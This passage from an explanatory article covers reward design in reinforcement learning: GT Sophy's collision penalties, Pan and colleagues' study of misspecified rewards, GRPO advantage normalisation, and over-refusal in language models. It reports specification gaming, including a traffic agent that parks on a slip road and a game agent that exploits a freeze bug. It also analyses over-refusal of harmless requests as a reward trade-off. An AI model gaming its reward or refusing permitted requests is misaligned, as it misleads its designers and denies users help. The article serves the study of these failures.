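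The researchers tuned the reward by hand, with separate weights for each of three tracks. Progress added to the reward, and leaving the track, touching walls and hitting other cars reduced it. When the reward covered only progress, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it rather than risk overtaking. So the researchers added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground. Dropping back and passing again gives no net reward, which rules out the kind of loop that the bicycle agent exploited.

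Collisions were harder to score because racing rules penalise only some contact, and human judges called stewards decide which. The agent could detect contact but couldn't tell who was at fault. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the agent's behaviour changed with the penalty.

| Penalty | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| For any contact, whoever caused it | Sometimes braked near opponents or gave way to them |
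| For any contact, and very large | Pulled off the road, waited for the others to pass, then drove alone |
| Only for contact that hand-written rules blamed on the agent | Pushed opponents aside and blocked them aggressively |
| Small for any contact, larger for the worst kinds | Raced competitively with few infractions |

The agent with the very large penalty resembles the car that stays parked, but it drove on once the danger had passed. It had learned to drive, and it kept away from other cars because its reward too strongly discouraged racing near them.

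The researchers wanted to train a classifier to assign blame, but they had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules with advice from stewards. Under every version, the agent still had some way to hit an opponent without a penalty. Just over a week before the first public event, in July 2021, testers warned that the stewards would disqualify these agents.

The researchers then switched to a combination of penalties. Any contact brought a small fixed penalty, and hitting a car from behind brought a further penalty that grew with the square of the difference in speed. On the fastest track, the agent also lost points for contact that was probably its own fault. At the July event, the four agents received two collision penalties and one warning, and the human team received one penalty. The agents lost by 86 points to 70, but won the rematch after further changes to the training, the network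 and the reward.

The early agents had been timid under a penalty for any contact, but the later ones were not. Sony AI credits better driving skill and better training opponents. The break-even calculation for the parked car also suggests that skill matters. A penalty that makes overtaking not worth the risk for a driver who hits someone on one attempt in five may hardly matter to a driver who does so on one in a hundred.

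Training opponents affected how the agents drove even when the reward stayed the same. Agents that trained against aggressive cars learned to avoid other cars and became uncompetitive, while agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions.

People still chose the final policy from candidates trained with the tuned weighted sum. As training continued, one version would be slightly better at overtaking and another at taking a difficult bend. Wurman and colleagues saved thousands of policies and kept those on the Pareto front for lap time against collisions and time off the track. A committee then reviewed rankings and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists.

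In Nature's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that human expertise had gone into the agent's inputs, its reward, its training opponents and the choice of policy. The agent's success did depend on that expertise. The task was also easier than road driving in some respects, since the agent knew the exact position of every nearby car, trained for each track separately and could crash any number of times.

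### A speed measure that kept cars off the motorway

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied faulty rewards systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each one, and scored the results with a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted. The last column of the table gives the number of faulty rewards under which the true score fell as the agents became more capable.

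| Task | What the designer wanted | Faults in the rewards | True score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Short journeys and smooth driving | Too little weight on acceleration; too little weight on lane changes; speed in place of journey time; speed measured only near a junction | 3 of 4 |
| Epidemic policy | A balance of health, economic and political costs | Too little weight on health; political cost left out | 1 of 2 |
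| Riverraid, a flying game | A high score with smooth movement | Too little weight on smooth movement; a penalty for shooting | 0 of 2 |
| Insulin dosing | Low total cost to the patient | Health risk in place of cost | 1 of 1 |

Four of the nine rewards had the right objectives but the wrong weights, and only one did harm. The other five measured the wrong thing or covered too small an area, and four did harm. The sample is small and the researchers chose the faults themselves, but the results suggest that a designer can spend too much effort on weights and too little on what each term measures.

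In the clearest case, cars join a motorway from a slip road. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and the agent sets the acceleration of the rest. The designer wants a short average journey time, but the reward uses average speed, which seems equivalent. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there.

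A made-up example with ten cars shows why stopping raises the reward:

| | The car merges | The car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of nine cars on the motorway | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Their time per kilometre | 50 s | 40 s |
| Speed of the car on the slip road | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Its time per kilometre | 50 s | over 600 s |
| Average speed | 20 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
| Average time | 50 s | over 96 s |

A speed can't fall below zero, so one stranded car can reduce the average speed by only a limited amount. Its journey time, however, keeps growing for as long as it waits.

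Unlike the car in the parking bay, which has yet to learn how to move without incurring the collision penalty, this car stands still because its reward favours doing so. More training would therefore not make it move.

### When a stronger agent does worse

In four of the five harmful cases, the true score dropped sharply once the agent passed some level of capability, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. At the transition, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. For example, it stopped merging. Intermediate behaviour probably scores badly, since a car that creeps on to the motorway holds up everyone behind it. A network that can learn to stop is therefore unlikely to go through a series of slightly worse merges first.

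Increasing other kinds of capability had similar effects. When the traffic agent could set its acceleration more finely, its reward stayed about the same but the true score fell. In Riverraid, longer training with the reward that put too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true score and then lowered it, although this reward is not among the five harmful cases.

A designer who tunes a reward on a small or briefly trained agent may therefore see nothing wrong. Knox and colleagues suspected that designers of driving rewards do roughly this, training the final agent for longer than the trial ones. Plotting performance against network size would not have helped predict the drop either, because there was little trend before it.

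Comparing the faulty reward with the true one can also mislead. Over 30 test runs per agent, the two usually had a strong positive correlation, even where the agent was exploiting the difference between them. The only negative correlation was between speed and journey time. Correlations were also lower for fully trained agents than for less trained ones. A designer who checks a reward against a person's ranking of trips would therefore need to include trips by the strongest agent available.

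Greater skill tends to remove faults that come from poor learning and to expose faults in the reward. Under the penalty for shooting in Riverraid, agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. (Some agents instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start while the clock ran, which earned them reward for surviving without shooting.) Greater skill also helped correct GT Sophy's timidity.

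Two of the five failures depend on whose goals count as the true ones. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because restrictions without visible illness may anger the public, but a health minister might well prefer it. In the insulin task, the larger network reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, a trade-off that a patient with good insurance would not call a failure. At the paper's prices of 1,350 dollars for an emergency visit and 0.32 dollars for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units.

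The researchers also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by measuring how much a policy's actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted one. In the merging task, three such detectors gave a bad policy a higher warning score than a good one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each detector did better on some tasks but fell below 60 per cent on at least one.

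### Several rewards for one answer

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Developers may reward a model for answering correctly, keeping answers short, using the right format and avoiding harm, and they often add these rewards together.

Many of them train the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm gives each answer an *advantage*:

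advantage = (reward for this answer − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the advantage formula loses information when the reward is a sum.

Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being right and 1 for being short, and the model writes two answers to each question:

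- One answer is long and wrong, and the other is short and wrong. The totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71.
- One answer is long and wrong, and the other is short and right. The totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71.

Training therefore reinforces a short, correct answer no more strongly than a short, wrong one. Liu and colleagues calculate an advantage for each reward separately and then add the advantages, which gives the short, correct answer 1.41 while the short, wrong one stays at 0.71. A final step rescales the totals across many questions without removing this difference.

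Rewards on different scales cause another problem. In one of the paper's tasks, a model learns to call software tools and is scored from −3 to 3 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. Suppose two of four answers score 3 for correctness and two score −3, and one answer in each pair has the right format. The standard deviation of the totals is about 3.5, so the right format adds 0.28 to an answer's advantage. If all four answers were equally correct, the standard deviation would be 0.58 and the right format would add 1.73, six times as much, even though the designer's weights are the same.

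*CorrGRPO* (2026) describes how large rewards that rise and fall together can outweigh a smaller one in this way. It keeps the summed reward but divides it by a quantity calculated from the correlations between rewards, which do not depend on the rewards' scales.

Leaving out the division altogether did not work in the tool-calling task. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters five times with each method and reported these averages:

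| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Separate advantages | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model learned to use tools almost as well but never learned the format. With a model twice as large, using separate advantages raised accuracy by only 1.7 points over GRPO and format by 0.6.

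Computing a separate advantage for each objective also changes the trade-off between them. If one of 16 answers is right and eight are short, being right adds 4 to an answer's advantage and being short adds only 1.9, even if the designer gives both the same weight. Rare successes count for more, which helps the model learn hard tasks, but the weights no longer set a fixed trade-off.

### Why a smaller weight did not help

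Models often learn the easy objective first. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with 1 point for a right answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The smallest model's length score became almost perfect within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness later recovered, but under GRPO it declined again after about 400 steps.

The obvious remedy is to give length a smaller weight. With a larger model, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.25 clearly changed how many answers ran over the limit, but cutting it to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the number.

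An example suggests why. Suppose the model solves a hard problem half the time with a long answer and 30 per cent of the time with a short one. Long answers earn 0.5 on average, and short ones earn 0.3 plus the weight on length. Short answers earn more at any weight above 0.2, so they still earn more when the weight is lowered from 1 to 0.5.

The researchers then gave the length reward only for correct answers. In the example, short answers would now earn 0.3 × (1 + weight) and would earn more than long ones only at weights above 0.67. The table shows results for the larger model on AIME, a set of 30 difficult competition problems.

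| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | Separate advantages | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For correct short answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For correct short answers | Separate advantages | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Changing the weight now had a steadier effect on length. The CaRL driving reward uses a similar idea when it multiplies progress by its other scores.

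The differences in accuracy are small. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 4.4-point gap between the two methods in the last two rows is little more than one problem. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, with the length reward given for any short answer, separate advantages produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. Accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and the same in one.

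It can be hard to predict which objective a model will learn first. *SAW* (2026) reports that in tool-calling training with equal weights, the correctness score levelled off quickly while the format score was still changing. It proposes weights that change with the stage of training, since fixed weights may suit only some stages.

### Short answers and refusals

A length penalty can make a model fail in much the same way that a collision penalty makes a car stay parked. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes a collapse in which a model's answer length and accuracy both drop suddenly and severely. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that writes only short, wrong answers may therefore produce no better ones to learn from, like the car that never leaves its parking space. The paper's remedy is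 also to reward brevity only in correct answers.

For language models, refusing to answer may be another equivalent of staying parked. Developers want models to be helpful and harmless, and a model that refuses every request does no harm. *Over-refusal* means turning down harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program.

Suppose a useful answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a harmful answer loses C points. Answering has the higher average reward only if the chance of harm is below 1/(1 + C), a threshold like the one for leaving the parking bay. The threshold is 10 per cent if C is 9 and 1 per cent if C is 99. If one in 50 people who ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix intends harm, the model should answer them all when C is 9. When C is 99, it should refuse them all, including the 49 in 50 who want to clean safely.

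One difference from the car is that often nobody sets C for a language model. Developers commonly collect people's judgements of answers, train a second model to predict those judgements and use its predictions as the reward. The penalty for harm then depends on what the judges preferred and on how accurately the second model learned those preferences. Learned rewards also have faults. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained too heavily to maximize one wrote summaries that people rated as worse.

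Refusals can also have causes outside the reward. A model may repeat refusals from example answers used earlier in its training, follow instructions from the company that runs it, or react to the word "kill" regardless of context. A separate filter may block the request before it reaches the model. Lack of practice also matters less, because a model that refuses questions about cleaning products still learns from its answers to other questions.

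A high refusal rate on harmless questions therefore does not show that the penalty for harm is too large. To check, a developer could compare returns, as with the parked car, by using the learned reward to score both the refusals and good answers written by people. If the answers score higher, the developer should look for the cause in the training, instructions and filters.
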